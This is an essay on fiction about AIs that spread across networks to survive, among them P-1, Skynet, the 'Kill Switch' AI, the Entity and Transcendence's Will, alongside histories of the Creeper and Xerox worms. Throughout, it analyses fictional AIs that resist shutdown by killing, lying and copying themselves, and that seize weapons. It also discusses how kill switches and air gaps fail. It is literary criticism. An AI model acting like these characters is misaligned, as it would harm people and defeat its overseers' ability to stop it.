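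Reviewers were fond of P-1. Kirkus Reviews found its character "outrageously fetching". The New York Times, quoted on PaperBackSwap's page for *The Adolescence of P-1*, praised the idea of the computer as a child, "little more than a baby emotionally". The novel's title supports this reading, as does P-1's search for its maker. Childishness works best as an excuse for the last explosion, which resembles a terrible tantrum, but it doesn't excuse the killing of Burke, which P-1 planned using a personality profile, a false display and an innocent man to give the fatal order.

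### Who thought of it first?

In *Fiction->History*, a post to a mailing list on internet history, Sheldon (2015) asked whether the book was a case of fiction predicting fact or driving it. One respondent vaguely remembered an earlier magazine version but could find no proof of it. He also recalled a flurry of stories about rogue programs in the magazine *Analog* in the late 1970s, so Ryan may have been one of several writers working on the idea.

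Writers had imagined trouble from computer networks much earlier. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), Joe, one of the world's linked home computers, becomes self-aware and decides to tell people whatever they ask. It helps them rob banks and poison their spouses. But Joe stays inside a single machine, and taking it offline restores order.

The idea of a program that copies itself may have come from a real one. On the science fiction site File 770, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford recalls noticing, while working at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, that faulty code travelled between computers when researchers shared programs. He wondered what would happen if someone spread code on purpose. He wrote a few lines of Fortran that attached themselves to other programs on their way to a particular terminal, and within hours they were turning up elsewhere.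 He thought evolution would favour code that was good at hiding and at using other people's computing time. He put such a program into a story in 1970.

David Gerrold's *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) is the closest rival to Ryan's book. A psychologist, David Auberson, guides HARLIE, an artificial intelligence, from childhood to adulthood. The novel is about HARLIE's fight against people who want to turn him off, and about whether he counts as human. It also describes a program called VIRUS that infects other computers. Five years before Ryan, Gerrold had both a machine that wants to live and a program that spreads. But HARLIE himself seems to stay in one place, and nobody has to hunt him across a network.

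John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) includes a hunt, but no machine in it wants to live. Its human hero, Nick Haflinger, takes revenge on the people who run a national data network by releasing a "tapeworm" into it. The tapeworm adds to itself as it travels. If someone disables one segment, the tapeworm sends a duplicate head to collect a spare copy stored at another station. One character says that nobody can kill it without demolishing the network. Byrd classes the novel as a story about "dumb" computers.

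Ryan's contribution was to give the spreading program itself a mind. P-1 has something to lose, so it copies itself to try to stay alive.

### From Creeper to the Xerox worm

Of these works, only Benford's story appeared before engineers began sending programs across a network. Creeper, which Bob Thomas wrote at the American research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, was probably the first program to move by itself over ARPANET. Wikipedia's *Creeper (program)* dates it to 1971 and gives the message it printed, "I'm the creeper: catch me if you can".

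*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper worked. It began to print a file, stopped, found another computer of the same kind, transferred itself and its files there, and started running again. It ran on only one machine at a time, so it left each machine when it moved to the next, as artificial intelligences do in films. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself, and another program, Reaper, to find the copies and shut them down. This was already P-1's plot on a small scale, except that Creeper did nothing to stop Reaper.

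John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where about a hundred computers stood idle at night. They wanted programs that could use many of these machines at once, and they called such a program a worm, after Brunner's tapeworm. They were already experimenting when a colleague pointed out the resemblance, so Brunner gave them a name and a very good description but did not inspire their first experiment.

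Their worm consisted of segments, each running on a different computer. A segment checked other machines in turn until it found an idle one, then sent it a request to restart and a copy of the program. The segments then exchanged messages, and if one stopped responding, the others found a replacement. Unlike P-1, the worm couldn't take over a computer that didn't accept the restart request. To earn users' trust, the engineers also left out the software for writing to a machine's disks.

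The simplest version, the Existential worm, did nothing except keep itself running, and did so only because Shoch and Hupp had designed it to. They wrote that its "sole purpose in life is to stay alive". They gave each segment a timer that shut it down after a random interval, because users reclaimed their machines too rarely to exercise the worm's recovery mechanism enough.

One night they left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of computers had crashed. They suspected the program had become corrupted while copying itself. Each new machine loaded the bad copy and crashed, which left the worm a segment short and still searching for another machine. Some of the computers were behind locked doors. The episode reminded the two men of Brunner's novel, with workers running around a building after a worm that keeps moving.

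But Shoch and Hupp had prepared a special message to stop every segment of the worm. They sent it, and all the segments stopped. This left a hundred dead machines around the building. Afterwards they built a "worm watcher" that could limit a worm's size or shut it down if it grew too much. Gregory attempted roughly the same thing with his destruct routine. The stop message worked at Xerox because the worm had no way to learn to ignore it.

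They also found that a distributed program can keep running after it is cut in two. If someone disconnected the middle of the network while a worm had one segment at each end, each segment treated the other as lost and replaced it with a new one. This left two worms, both still running when the connection came back. If a program like P-1 behaved the same way, an army that cut its telephone lines might have two copies to deal with.

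In their acknowledgements, Shoch and Hupp recommended *The Adolescence of P-1* to readers interested in both science fiction and programs of this kind. Newspapers also connected the Xerox experiment to fiction. The Christian Science Monitor's *The worm that invades computers* compared it to a Theodore Roszak story about a society that grinds to a halt, and wrongly said that the worm destroyed whatever programs other computers were running. The Xerox worm looked for idle machines so that it wouldn't interrupt anyone.

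A worm written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, reached the internet on 2 November 1988. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Program*, describes how it used flaws in common software to break into computers and copy itself, spread to thousands of machines and disrupted the network for days. Sheldon, who knew mainframes well in 1977, remembers thinking then that Ryan's novel was too far-fetched, but he now calls P-1 a "Morris-class" worm.

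## Skynet, "Kill Switch" and the Entity

P-1 spread across the country before it started killing. Skynet, probably the best-known hostile computer in film, did the reverse. It started a nuclear war in *The Terminator* (1984), but the story that people had tried to switch it off was added in the 1991 sequel, and it didn't spread to other people's computers until the third film, in 2003. By then an episode of *The X-Files* had already shown an AI loose on the internet, and two *Mission: Impossible* films did the same in 2023 and 2025.

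None of these machines has P-1's charm. They also gave their writers a problem, because the heroes of an action story need something to attack, and a program on the internet has no single location.

### Skynet gets a plug

In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier who has travelled back from 2029, tells Sarah Connor Skynet's history in a few lines while they hide from a Terminator, a robot in human flesh that has come to kill her. Skynet was a network of defence computers that a firm called Cyberdyne Systems built for the American military. Reese tells her that people say it got smart. It saw all humans as a threat, including the ones on its own side, and "decided our fate in a microsecond". He doesn't mention anyone trying to switch it off, so in this version Skynet attacks without provocation.

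Skynet's struggle to survive comes at the end of the war. By 2029 human fighters under Sarah's son, John, have destroyed its defence grid. Other machines in this plot escape to another computer, but Skynet has nowhere to go, so it sends the Terminator back to 1984 to kill Sarah before John is born. P-1 killed a man because it predicted that he would become dangerous. Skynet already knows what John will do, but Sarah herself has done nothing to it.

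Skynet's failed attempt to save itself in the first film is part of the reason it exists in the second. After Sarah crushes the Terminator in a hydraulic press, Cyberdyne recovers the machine's damaged processor and one arm, and its engineers study them to develop the technology that will become Skynet. The processor gives Cyberdyne a design but doesn't contain a copy of Skynet's mind.

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) adds an attempt to shut Skynet down. The story now comes from a second Terminator, which the adult John has reprogrammed and sent back to protect his younger self. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from people. It learns quickly and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet then fires American missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counter-attack will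 kill its enemies in America.

Skynet controls one country's nuclear missiles and fires them at a second country so that the second country will fire back at the people trying to switch Skynet off. The expectation of retaliation is supposed to deter a nuclear attack, but it is Skynet's reason for launching one. Colossus used the same kind of weapon to make people obey, which Skynet does not try to do.

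This version of Skynet has the best claim to sympathy. Its operators try to shut it down just after it becomes aware, and nobody seems to have tried talking to it first. It could plead self-defence, but the threat comes from its operators, and it responds by killing most of the human race. It then spends decades hunting the survivors and working some of them as slaves in camps, which is not self-defence even if the first missile was.

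Nothing in the film prompts the audience to weigh this up. Skynet has no voice, face or scene of its own in either of the first two films, and the audience hears about the attempt to unplug it from a robot speaking in a flat voice. HAL killed fewer people, and the audience hears him sing as he is shut down.

In *Terminator 2*, the audience is meant to sympathize instead with a robot that accepts its own shutdown. John and Sarah raid Cyberdyne with Miles Dyson, the engineer who is about to invent Skynet's processor. They destroy the old processor, the arm and most of the research, but Dyson is killed. The last surviving processor is in the friendly Terminator's head. It can't destroy itself, so it asks Sarah to lower it into a vat of molten steel, and John cries as it goes down.

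The raid can succeed because Skynet is still a research project in one company's building. The heroes know where to take the explosives.

### An AI with a home address

William Gibson, who coined the word "cyberspace", wrote the *X-Files* episode "Kill Switch" with fellow science fiction writer Tom Maddox. In it, an AI has been living on the internet for years. About 18 million people watched the episode on 15 February 1998, when many viewers were still getting used to the internet.

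A sick man named Donald Gelman sits in a Washington diner late at night, trying to get into a system from his laptop. Meanwhile, a voice on the telephone tells several drug dealers that a man they are looking for is at the same diner, and two US marshals get a call about an escaped prisoner. Gelman gets in, inserts a disc and holds his finger over the enter key. "You won't feel a thing," he promises the machine, according to the transcript at The X Files Transcripts Archive. Then the marshals burst in, everyone draws a gun, and Gelman dies in the crossfire.

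The AI has used a handful of phone calls to kill the man who wrote it, a second or so before he could shut it down. Like the machine in Brown's story, it prevents the shutdown rather than avenging it afterwards. It has no lightning, so it uses the telephone network to lie to armed people.

The FBI agents Fox Mulder and Dana Scully learn the AI's history from Esther Nairn, a programmer who worked with Gelman. Fifteen years earlier, he had written an interlocking set of viruses and released them onto the network to evolve. Esther, Gelman and their colleague David Markham looked after the resulting AI and were, in her words, "weaning it". Then Gelman noticed that it had begun to show intention as well as consciousness. It escaped before they could stop it and wouldn't come when they called. Esther says it is no longer a program but "wildlife loose on the net".

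The AI also controls a military satellite with a weapon that can burn a target on the ground. It listens to all communications and can recognise Esther's voice, so she hasn't used a telephone for more than a month. Mulder's hacker friends open Gelman's email on his laptop, and a message there leads the agents to the shipping container where she has been hiding. Esther guesses that somebody gave away her location by using the laptop to go online. The satellite destroys the container just after she and the agents drive off.

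This gives the AI the advantage that its hunters usually have. P-1 could not burn down Burke's office when he traced it, but anyone hunting Gelman's AI has to avoid phones and the internet, because using either lets the AI locate and target them.

The kill switch is the program on Gelman's disc, a chain of viruses that should find the AI and immobilise it. He has hidden it behind a recording of the Platters' song "Twilight Time". Esther thinks he already tried to send part of it over the internet, but the transfer was so slow that the AI had time to defend itself. Somebody now has to find the AI's "home node", where its main hardware is, and insert the disc by hand.

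The review *Reopening The X-Files* (2012) points out that the story has two kill switches, the virus and the home node, and finds the second hard to believe. Why would an AI that lives on the internet need a home, and how did it build one? Esther answers that the AI can't stay hidden on the network indefinitely until it learns to disguise itself completely. Her other remark, that it needs a huge amount of bandwidth, is more convincing. The line to the node carries 45 megabits a second, roughly 800 times as much as a home modem of the time. A program runs slowly if its parts are on different machines and have to wait for each other over slow connections, so an AI in 1998 had a decent reason to keep much of itself in one place.

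The construction work is harder to explain. A company with no other known existence pays for the line, and an AI that can telephone drug dealers can presumably order computers as well. The episode wisely leaves out who plugged them in. The critic argues more generally that defeating a very clever AI takes even more cleverness, and one television episode doesn't have much time for that. The home node saves time because it is a physical place Mulder can drive to.

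Mulder finds the AI in a trailer on a derelict chicken farm in Virginia. Markham's body is inside, in a harness and a virtual-reality headset. Cables seize Mulder, and he finds himself in an imaginary hospital where nurses threaten to amputate his limbs unless he reveals where the kill switch is. The AI traps Scully and Esther on a swing bridge by moving it. Scully persuades Esther to throw the laptop into the river, and the satellite fires on it. They still have the disc, and when they reach the trailer, Scully feeds it to the AI, which lets Mulder go.

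Esther stays behind. She has already told Scully that she lied about her work with Gelman. She and Markham were lovers who had planned to upload themselves, which in fiction means transferring a human mind into a computer. They wanted to give up their bodies and live forever in the AI's network, merged into one. Gelman forbade it because he feared the AI and what would happen if other people followed them. Both men are now dead. Esther may hope that Markham uploaded himself before he died, or she may have nobody left outside the network. She connects herself to it, and her body dies moments before the satellite destroys the trailer.

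Later Mulder's friends receive a message that reads "Bite me", one of Esther's favourite replies to Scully. Something on the network has her memories, or at least her way of talking. It is unclear whether it is Esther, just as it is unclear whether a program that copies itself has escaped. The original Esther dies at once, so the writers avoid an awkward scene in which she and the copy both exist.

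The trip to Virginia rescued Mulder, but it doesn't seem to have stopped the AI. The last shot shows a similar trailer in Nebraska, with security cameras following a boy who has come to fetch his football. Either the AI had a second trailer or something has built it a new one.

Esther explains Gelman's murder as the AI "protecting itself", though she doesn't think that was its only motive. Asked why it didn't just burn him from orbit, she says that it needed to impress its creator and that the massacre shows its sense of humour. Gelman himself quotes *King Lear* on the pain of having a thankless child. This could have been a sad story about a father who decides to kill his child, but the episode never gives the AI's side. Awards Daily's *X-Files Flashback* complains that the episode lacks a central villain, since its AI is only a faceless computer entity. An AI with so little presence is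 also hard to pity. Any feeling the episode has for life inside the machine comes through Esther, who thinks that life is worth dying for.

### Nothing to blow up

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Skynet no longer runs in a single place. Sarah and John's raid on Cyberdyne only delayed the war, and the military is developing Skynet again under Lieutenant General Robert Brewster. When a strange virus starts to invade computers worldwide, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses Brewster to use Skynet against it. He does, but the virus is Skynet itself, and the machines at his base start killing people.

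In this film, people connect Skynet to everything in the hope of saving their network, rather than panicking and trying to switch it off. They unknowingly give Skynet what is in effect an order to delete itself, but it has already escaped by then. Skynet resembles P-1 more than it did in the earlier films, because it spreads quietly and reveals itself only once it no longer depends on anyone's goodwill.

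The dying Brewster sends his daughter, Kate, and John to a bunker in the Sierra Nevada, which John believes houses Skynet's core. They fight their way there and find an old fallout shelter. As Terminator Wiki's *Terminator 3* explains, there is no core, because Skynet is software running on thousands of computers. Brewster lied so that the pair would survive. The missiles launch, and John answers the frightened voices on the radio.

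Most of the film is a race, like the one in *Terminator 2*, to a place where the heroes can defeat Skynet, but no such place exists. Skynet is a distributed program, so there is nothing they can blow up to stop it. They would have to remove it from every infected computer in the world within minutes. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 3* entry notes that the bunker's equipment is too basic to take on Skynet, and reads the film's message as an instruction to find a partner and hide. But the old equipment also helps make the bunker a good refuge, because it doesn't connect to modern networks and so Skynet isn't in it.

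*'Terminator 3'*, an article on Space.com, is lukewarm about most of the film but says it finds its purpose in the final act, when software "finds a way". The ending also removes most of Skynet's excuse for attacking, which in the 1991 film was that it was about to lose its power supply. In the 2003 film, the people at the base believe they are helping Skynet, and no operator is in a position to shut it down. The film gives no reason for the war except the one Reese gave in the 1984 film, that Skynet regards people as a threat.

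The film ignores a worse problem. If Skynet runs on ordinary computers in offices and homes, its nuclear attack would destroy many of them along with the cities they are in, and the rest would still need electricity. A military computer in a hardened building might have survived the war. Spreading across many machines protects Skynet from people who try to switch them off one at a time, but not from a disaster that hits them all at once.

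Later films in the series were inconsistent in how they handled a villain with no centre. In *Terminator Salvation* (2009), Skynet has fortified bases again, and the heroes destroy one in San Francisco while most of its network survives. Skynet also exploits the resistance's desire for a kill switch by leaking a signal that supposedly deactivates its machines. When the resistance's commanders try the signal, Skynet traces it to their submarine and kills them. The film also finally gives Skynet a face, but only by having it imitate people the hero has known, chiefly a dead scientist.

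*Terminator Genisys* (2015) turns Skynet into an operating system that will link everyone's devices, and the heroes have to stop it before it launches. Skynet now appears in person to argue that its existence is inevitable, and asks, "Why can't you just accept that?" The plea carries little weight coming from a machine that has sent killers through time to secure its own birth, even though the heroes want to kill it before it has done anything in their timeline. They blow up the building, but a scene during the credits shows that Skynet's core, which John couldn't find in the 2003 film, has survived underground.

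In *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which ignores every film after the second, the raid on Cyberdyne erased Skynet. The Terminators it had already sent back in time continue their missions, and one kills John in 1998. The killing can't protect Skynet, which will now never exist, but nobody is left to call it off. With no further orders, this Terminator gradually develops something like a conscience and begins sending Sarah anonymous warnings about other Terminators.

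The comic *The Terminator: Tempest* makes a similar point about peace. The resistance has destroyed Skynet's master control and expects the rest to collapse, but the separate complexes don't need a leader and go on fighting. Unlike P-1, which could agree to open the door, they have no leader who could surrender.

### The Entity wants a vault

In the *Mission: Impossible* films, the AI that has spread everywhere does plan for the war it intends to start. The villain of *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), which President Biden watched, calls itself the Entity. The director, Christopher McQuarrie, and his colleagues thought of it only after Nicholas Hoult, who was to play the human villain, dropped out in 2020. They finished filming in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made talking to an AI common.

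The Entity began as a cyber weapon. Its makers meant to test it by having it sabotage the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian stealth submarine, but it went rogue. On the submarine's first voyage, it tricks the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, then disappears into cyberspace. By the time the spy Ethan Hunt hears about it, it can control defence, intelligence and financial networks around the world. Because it was built to attack computer systems, it presumably didn't have to learn how to break into them, as P-1 did.

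The Entity's source code, the text its programmers wrote to build it, is still in a locked chamber in the wreck. The chamber opens with a key in two halves. Whoever has the source code can destroy the Entity or control it. The governments want the key mainly so they can control the Entity, but Hunt wants to destroy it, which puts him at odds with his own side.

Finding a program's source code wouldn't give someone control of the copies already running elsewhere, though the films make it sound as if it would. Control would be especially unlikely if those copies had changed themselves since. But the code would show how the program works and where its weaknesses might be, and a programmer could use that to write a weapon against it. The films eventually use the code in roughly this way. Hunt's friend Luther Stickell writes malware called the Poison Pill, which is useless until someone combines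 it with the module from the submarine.

The Entity can't pick up a key, so it needs people to act for it. Its chief agent, Gabriel, kills Denlinger, the American intelligence chief who knows what the key opens. He also tries to kill his own lieutenant, Paris, because the Entity has predicted that she will betray them now that Hunt has spared her life. She survives and tells Hunt about the submarine, so the prediction comes true, possibly only because Gabriel acted on it. P-1 made the same kind of mistake with Burke.

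In *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity is taking over one country's nuclear arsenal after another with the help of a doomsday cult, and will control all the missiles in three days. It shows Hunt a vision of nuclear war and demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa so that it can survive.

The Entity already has copies everywhere, but it still needs a vault if it is going to start a nuclear war, because one protected machine would then be worth more than thousands of exposed ones. The Entity has planned for this difficulty, which *Terminator 3* passed over.

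The rest of the plan is less impressive, starting with the war. The Entity is about as safe as a program could be, and the war is the one thing that would force it out of nearly all its hiding places. If it fears the source code, it could concentrate on the few people who might reach the wreck. It may reason that as long as there are governments, one of them will eventually find a way to control it, so it had better remove them all. That motive is much the same as Skynet's in 1984, but it still means accepting a certain catastrophe to avoid something that might never happen.

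The Entity would also need someone to look after the vault, because hardware wears out. Skynet has factories and robots to repair its machines, while the Entity has a cult, whose members would have to live through the war, and Gabriel, whom it has already abandoned. Čapek's robots faced a similar problem after winning their war, when they found that they couldn't make any more robots.

The Entity is defeated because it tries to move into the bunker all at once instead of sending a copy. Hunt's team plans to use the submarine's module and the Poison Pill to trick it into entering a small physical drive when it thinks it is entering the bunker's mainframe. The drive can trap the whole Entity only if moving there removes it from every other computer in the world, as usually happens in films. It would have been more sensible for the Entity to put a copy in the bunker and keep the others running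 until the missiles had landed, since the team would then have caught only the copy. Even P-1 seems to have left something behind when it moved to Pi-Delta.

There may be a technical excuse for the Entity gathering in one place. The Poison Pill might force all its parts to come together, or the Entity might be a distributed program that can't leave half of itself behind and still function. The heroes win because the Entity wants to be in one place, and the plot needs some such excuse for that. Otherwise they would have no central machine to switch off, like John Connor in the 2003 film.

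Hunt gets the Poison Pill back from Gabriel after a chase in two biplanes and plugs it into the module while parachuting. In the bunker, his teammate Grace traps the Entity just before it can launch.

The Entity comes closest to pleading for its life when it demands the bunker, while also presenting a vision of everyone else's death. The films never suggest that it might suffer or that its makers might owe it anything. Its makers built it to sabotage other people's machines, which arguably gave it little chance of turning out well, but nobody in the story makes this argument. Audiences direct most of their hatred at Gabriel because he has a face and kills a woman Hunt loves. The Entity is mostly a background threat that often imitates other people's voices.

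Hunt spends two films keeping others from getting the Entity, but he doesn't destroy it in the end. He hands his government the ruined module. In Trafalgar Square, Grace gives him the drive containing the Entity, and he walks off into the crowd with it.

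## Stories that take the machine's side

In *Transcendence* (2014), an uploaded scientist's wife and friends have to decide whether to destroy him, and the ending suggests that they decided wrongly. By contrast, nobody in the *Mission: Impossible* films asks whether it is wrong to trap the Entity in a drive. Two short stories are told from the point of view of a machine that people are killing, by accident in one and on purpose in the other. The first *M3GAN* film gives the audience good reason to want its murderous doll switched off, and the sequel brings her back as a heroine.

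### Attacks that backfire

Will Caster (Johnny Depp) and his wife, Evelyn, are trying to build a conscious machine. A militant group called Revolutionary Independence From Technology, or RIFT, attacks several AI laboratories at once, and one of its members shoots Will with a polonium-laced bullet. He has about a month to live. Evelyn uploads his mind into the project's computer, and after his body dies, the machine asks her to connect it to the internet.

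Will's best friend, Max Waters, believes the machine is only an imitation of Will and wants to shut it down, so Evelyn throws him out. RIFT kidnaps Max and uses his phone to find her. She sends Will onto the internet by satellite and escapes just before the militants destroy the computers he was running on.

Baum, who studies global catastrophes, points out in *Film Review* (2014) that RIFT's attacks keep backfiring. Will would not have been uploaded if the militants had left him alone or killed him outright. Their raid then hurries Evelyn into putting him online. Later they publish a video of a man Will has healed, who can now lift an 800-pound object. They expect outrage, but the video attracts volunteers who want the same treatment. Unlike RIFT, HAL's crewmates hadn't shot anyone, but they also brought on the disaster they were trying to prevent.

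Over the next two years, Will and Evelyn turn Brightwood, a dying desert town, into a research centre. Will develops nanotechnology, machines about as small as molecules, that can rebuild damaged flesh. Mind Matters' *Transcendence Review, Part 2* (2022) describes his first patient, a construction worker whom robbers have beaten up. Will heals him, but also puts a device in his skull that connects him to the internet and lets Will take over his body. Will uses the man's body so that he can touch Evelyn again, and she is appalled. He then heals and connects the rest of the town, and releases the machines into the soil. They rise into the clouds and spread with the rain.

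The FBI and Joseph Tagger, a government scientist who taught the Casters, decide that Will has to be stopped and join forces with RIFT, the group that murdered him. Baum notes that the FBI agent also thinks RIFT would be a useful group to blame if anything went wrong. By now Will has spread to networked computers all over the world, so there is no single target to destroy, as John Connor found in *Terminator 3*. Max, who has joined RIFT, helps write a virus that will delete Will everywhere but also shut down the internet and the world's electricity supply.

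Evelyn agrees to carry the virus in her body so that it will infect Will when he uploads her mind. He meets her in a new body that looks like his old one, and knows at once that she is carrying it. Outside, the attackers grow impatient and start shelling. According to The New Atlantis, their target is the solar panels that power the complex.

Will has far more power than Colossus had but uses much less force. Colossus answered sabotage by killing thousands of people. Will kills nobody, as Mind Matters points out, and uses strips of nanomachines to pin the attackers to the ground. According to TV Tropes, the townspeople who defend him take automatic gunfire to the chest and get up again within a minute.

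The best case against Will is that he can take over the bodies of the people he healed whenever he likes, and nothing suggests that they agreed to this. Mind Matters complains that the film never shows how they feel about it or why none of them resists. This omission helps Will, because one scene of a man struggling to regain control of his body would have made the attackers look like rescuers.

### Did Will mean well?

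The shelling fatally wounds Evelyn. Bree, the leader of RIFT, then threatens to kill Max unless Will uploads the virus. Will has enough power left to upload it or to heal Evelyn, but not both. Evelyn tells him that Max shouldn't die for what she and Will have done, and Will uploads the virus. Bree's threat is odd because she believes that Will isn't human, and it could only work on someone who cared about Max.

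In *Transcendence*, Will and Evelyn die together, and the lights go out around the world. Three years later, Max visits their garden and sees a drop of water fall from a sunflower and clean a puddle of oil. The garden is inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, which has protected some of Will's machines from the virus. The scene shows that Will was repairing the planet, as Evelyn had always wanted, whereas a trace of the AI that survives to the last scene in these stories is usually a threat. The director, Wally Pfister, says in CinemaBlend's *Transcendence Director Explains The Twist Ending* that everything Will does is for Evelyn.

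Baum observes that the attackers succeed only because Will decides to take the virus. The SF Encyclopedia entry *Transcendence* argues that Will must have been complicit in his own death, since he could surely have found a way to survive an attack he saw coming. On this reading, he decided that people are better off without advanced AI, like the robots in Asimov's later work that withdraw so that humanity can develop by itself. But Will makes his choice while his wife is dying and someone is threatening to kill his friend Max, so he is probably thinking more about Max than about the future of humanity.

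Even a well-meaning Will might have been too dangerous to leave running. Baum's verdict on killing him depends on whether the internet and other electronics would ever come back. He argues that humanity can last no more than about a billion years on Earth without them, but with them could settle other planets and last vastly longer. Will was already moving in that direction, he seemed happy, and he had made people healthier and begun to clean up the environment. Baum concludes that killing Will was a mistake if the blackout is permanent but right if it is temporary, because people would then have time to think and would probably handle the next AI more carefully.

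The argument depends on Will being more likely than not to have kept doing good. The evidence is his two years of good works, but a machine that wanted power might have started the same way, since healing people brings Will recruits. Baum lists the health of Will's patients among the benefits but leaves out that Will can control them. Earlier in the review he calls Will "highly undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the list. He also leaves out the people who would die if the world suddenly lost its electricity. A guess on TV Tropes puts the toll at millions or even billions. That many deaths would make killing Will much harder to defend, even if the power came back after a few years.

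On Rotten Tomatoes, 19% of critics and 37% of the audience rated the film favourably. The film earned about $103 million worldwide on a budget of at least $100 million, which made it a flop because cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales.

SF Encyclopedia suggests that the film's ambiguity unsettled audiences used to clear heroes and villains. Pfister wanted viewers to be confused about which side to be on, but The Dissolve found the film's view of technology "more confused than ambiguous", and Grantland's *Nano Tech* took Will to be seeking world domination. Grantland's reviewer also complained that nobody seems to know what Will is trying to do, yet everybody agrees he must be stopped. That is a fair criticism of the drama, but it is also quite a good case for Will, because his enemies black out the world on a suspicion.

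A simpler explanation is that Will becomes sympathetic too late in the film. The sequence that explains his motives lasts less than a minute, according to Mind Matters, and it comes after he has died. During HAL's deactivation, the audience has several minutes to feel sorry for him while he can still speak.

### Four scientists at the cinema

While the film was still showing, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They argued that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain, and that a machine better than people at designing machines could then improve itself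 repeatedly. They allowed that this might happen differently than in the film.

Hawking, Russell and Tegmark compared humanity to people who receive a message from a superior alien civilisation saying it will arrive in a few decades, and who reply that they'll leave the lights on. They said that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. One of those institutes is CSER, whose notice *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines* lists all three as advisers to the institute. They were therefore partly recommending their own cause, although the shortage of researchers in 2014 was real.

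Pfister told CinemaBlend that technology can be good or bad depending on whose hands it is in. In their article, which doesn't discuss whether Will deserved to die, Hawking and his colleagues thought this was true only in the short term, and that in the long term the question was whether anyone could control AI at all. The plot fits their view better than Pfister's, because Evelyn controls Will at first but within two years can stop him only if he lets her.

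### A trading program with twenty minutes to live

A short story can tell readers what a machine is thinking, while viewers of *Transcendence* have to guess what Will is thinking. Evans's *Flash Crash*, which the fiction podcast Escape Pod released in 2019, follows a stock-trading program called MAISIE. Evans writes in the first sentence that she was seven years old "on the day she woke up and died".

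Nobody is trying to switch MAISIE off. One Thursday, an American radar in Greenland detects what may be a missile or just dirt on a lens. The automated defence systems of eight countries react to one another's precautions, and soon nuclear missiles are in the air. MAISIE notices only that the market is behaving wildly. As her designers intended, she buys more room in the cloud, on other people's computers that anyone can rent over the internet.

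MAISIE therefore spreads across the network to make money. She uses the extra computers to trade on the end of the world, earns three trillion dollars in six and a half seconds and spends it on more computers. But her goal is to maximise the value of her portfolio over an infinite period, and a nuclear war would close the stock exchange. She estimates that it would reopen in about thirty thousand years, based on how long it stayed shut after the September 11 attacks, so she has an instrumental reason to save civilisation before she has any feelings about it. Those feelings develop as she tries to understand why people value things that have no market price. She alters herself to be more like the people she is modelling, and this makes her conscious.

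The computers MAISIE has bought can't save her, because the first explosion will send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys unprotected electronics across half the planet. She tries to redirect the missiles, then to shoot them down, but the armed forces have kept their most important computers off the network and left the last steps to people. These are sensible precautions against a machine like Skynet, and they stop MAISIE from saving everyone. They also stop her from crashing full passenger planes into the missiles, which she would have done without a qualm. The story is so fast and funny that it is easy to miss this.

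When she runs out of ideas, MAISIE becomes furious that people have murdered her, "their own daughter". Servers explode and networks collapse, but most of what she burns down is a palace in her imagination. She then waits to die, alone and miserable, until she looks through a webcam and sees Amit Patel, a junior programmer hiding in her basement. He once wrote a few hundred lines of her code, so she decides that he is her father, or one of dozens. He is crying on the floor, and this makes her sad.

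MAISIE grieves in advance for seven billion people, whereas P-1 grieved for one man. She spends her last minutes directing people to shelters through their phones and driving them out of the cities in any car she can control. She fusses over them like a parent, reminding them to wear a sweater because a cold winter is coming. She sends Amit to the gold vaults under the Federal Reserve, although she has calculated that they almost certainly aren't deep enough. The few survivors blame the algorithms, which is unfair to MAISIE because she tried to save people from missiles that other algorithms launched.

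Soon after waking, MAISIE also creates countless small minds that can feel joy and pain, then swallows them all and wipes their disks. Evans compares her to Saturn eating his son in Goya's painting, then quickly moves on. If destroying MAISIE with missiles counts as killing her, then she has just killed a great many others like herself. But none of them has a name or speaks, so a reader close to tears over MAISIE may not think about them.

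### Whose children?

Evans says straight away that MAISIE is a program. In Lightspeed's *Exile from Extinction*, Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, leaves the reader to guess what the main character is, and calls that character "you". You are hiding in a tiny spacecraft above the Earth, with your children in stasis, while a robotic warship hunts down other refugees. Over the radio you hear your friends screaming as the enemy kills them, or cuts into their minds and turns them into slaves. Humans and AIs are at war, and a mushroom cloud has just risen over Nevada. Most readers who have seen a *Terminator* film will assume that the AIs are winning.

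You escape by setting off a nuclear weapon near the missile that is chasing you. Then you set out for Alpha Centauri, pushed by a laser near Mercury that shines on your sail. The laser cuts out after six months, which lengthens the journey from 38 years to nearly a thousand. You could sleep through it, but you might be needed for repairs. After twenty years alone, you hear dead friends calling you a coward. You wake the children to keep yourself sane, which you consider the cruellest choice available.

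The children eventually ask why they had to leave. You tell them that people created true AI out of love. The makers first tried to bind the AIs with unbreakable rules, as Asimov had imagined, but any mind that could grow could get round them. The makers then hid kill switches in the AIs' code. When the AIs became more intelligent than people, frightened people began calling for them to be eliminated, and some AIs wanted to strike first. You argued for peace, so you helped the other side to strike first. The reader learns only a few paragraphs from the end that the other side was humanity, that you are an AI, and that your thousand children are programs running on the ship's computers.

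The ending changes the meaning of earlier lines. Near the start of the voyage, you think bitterly that "at least they gave us immortality before they turned to genocide". "They" are the people who gave the AIs immortality, though the line at first seems to be about machines that once helped people. The robotic warship was working for humans, and the minds that the enemy cut open were software.

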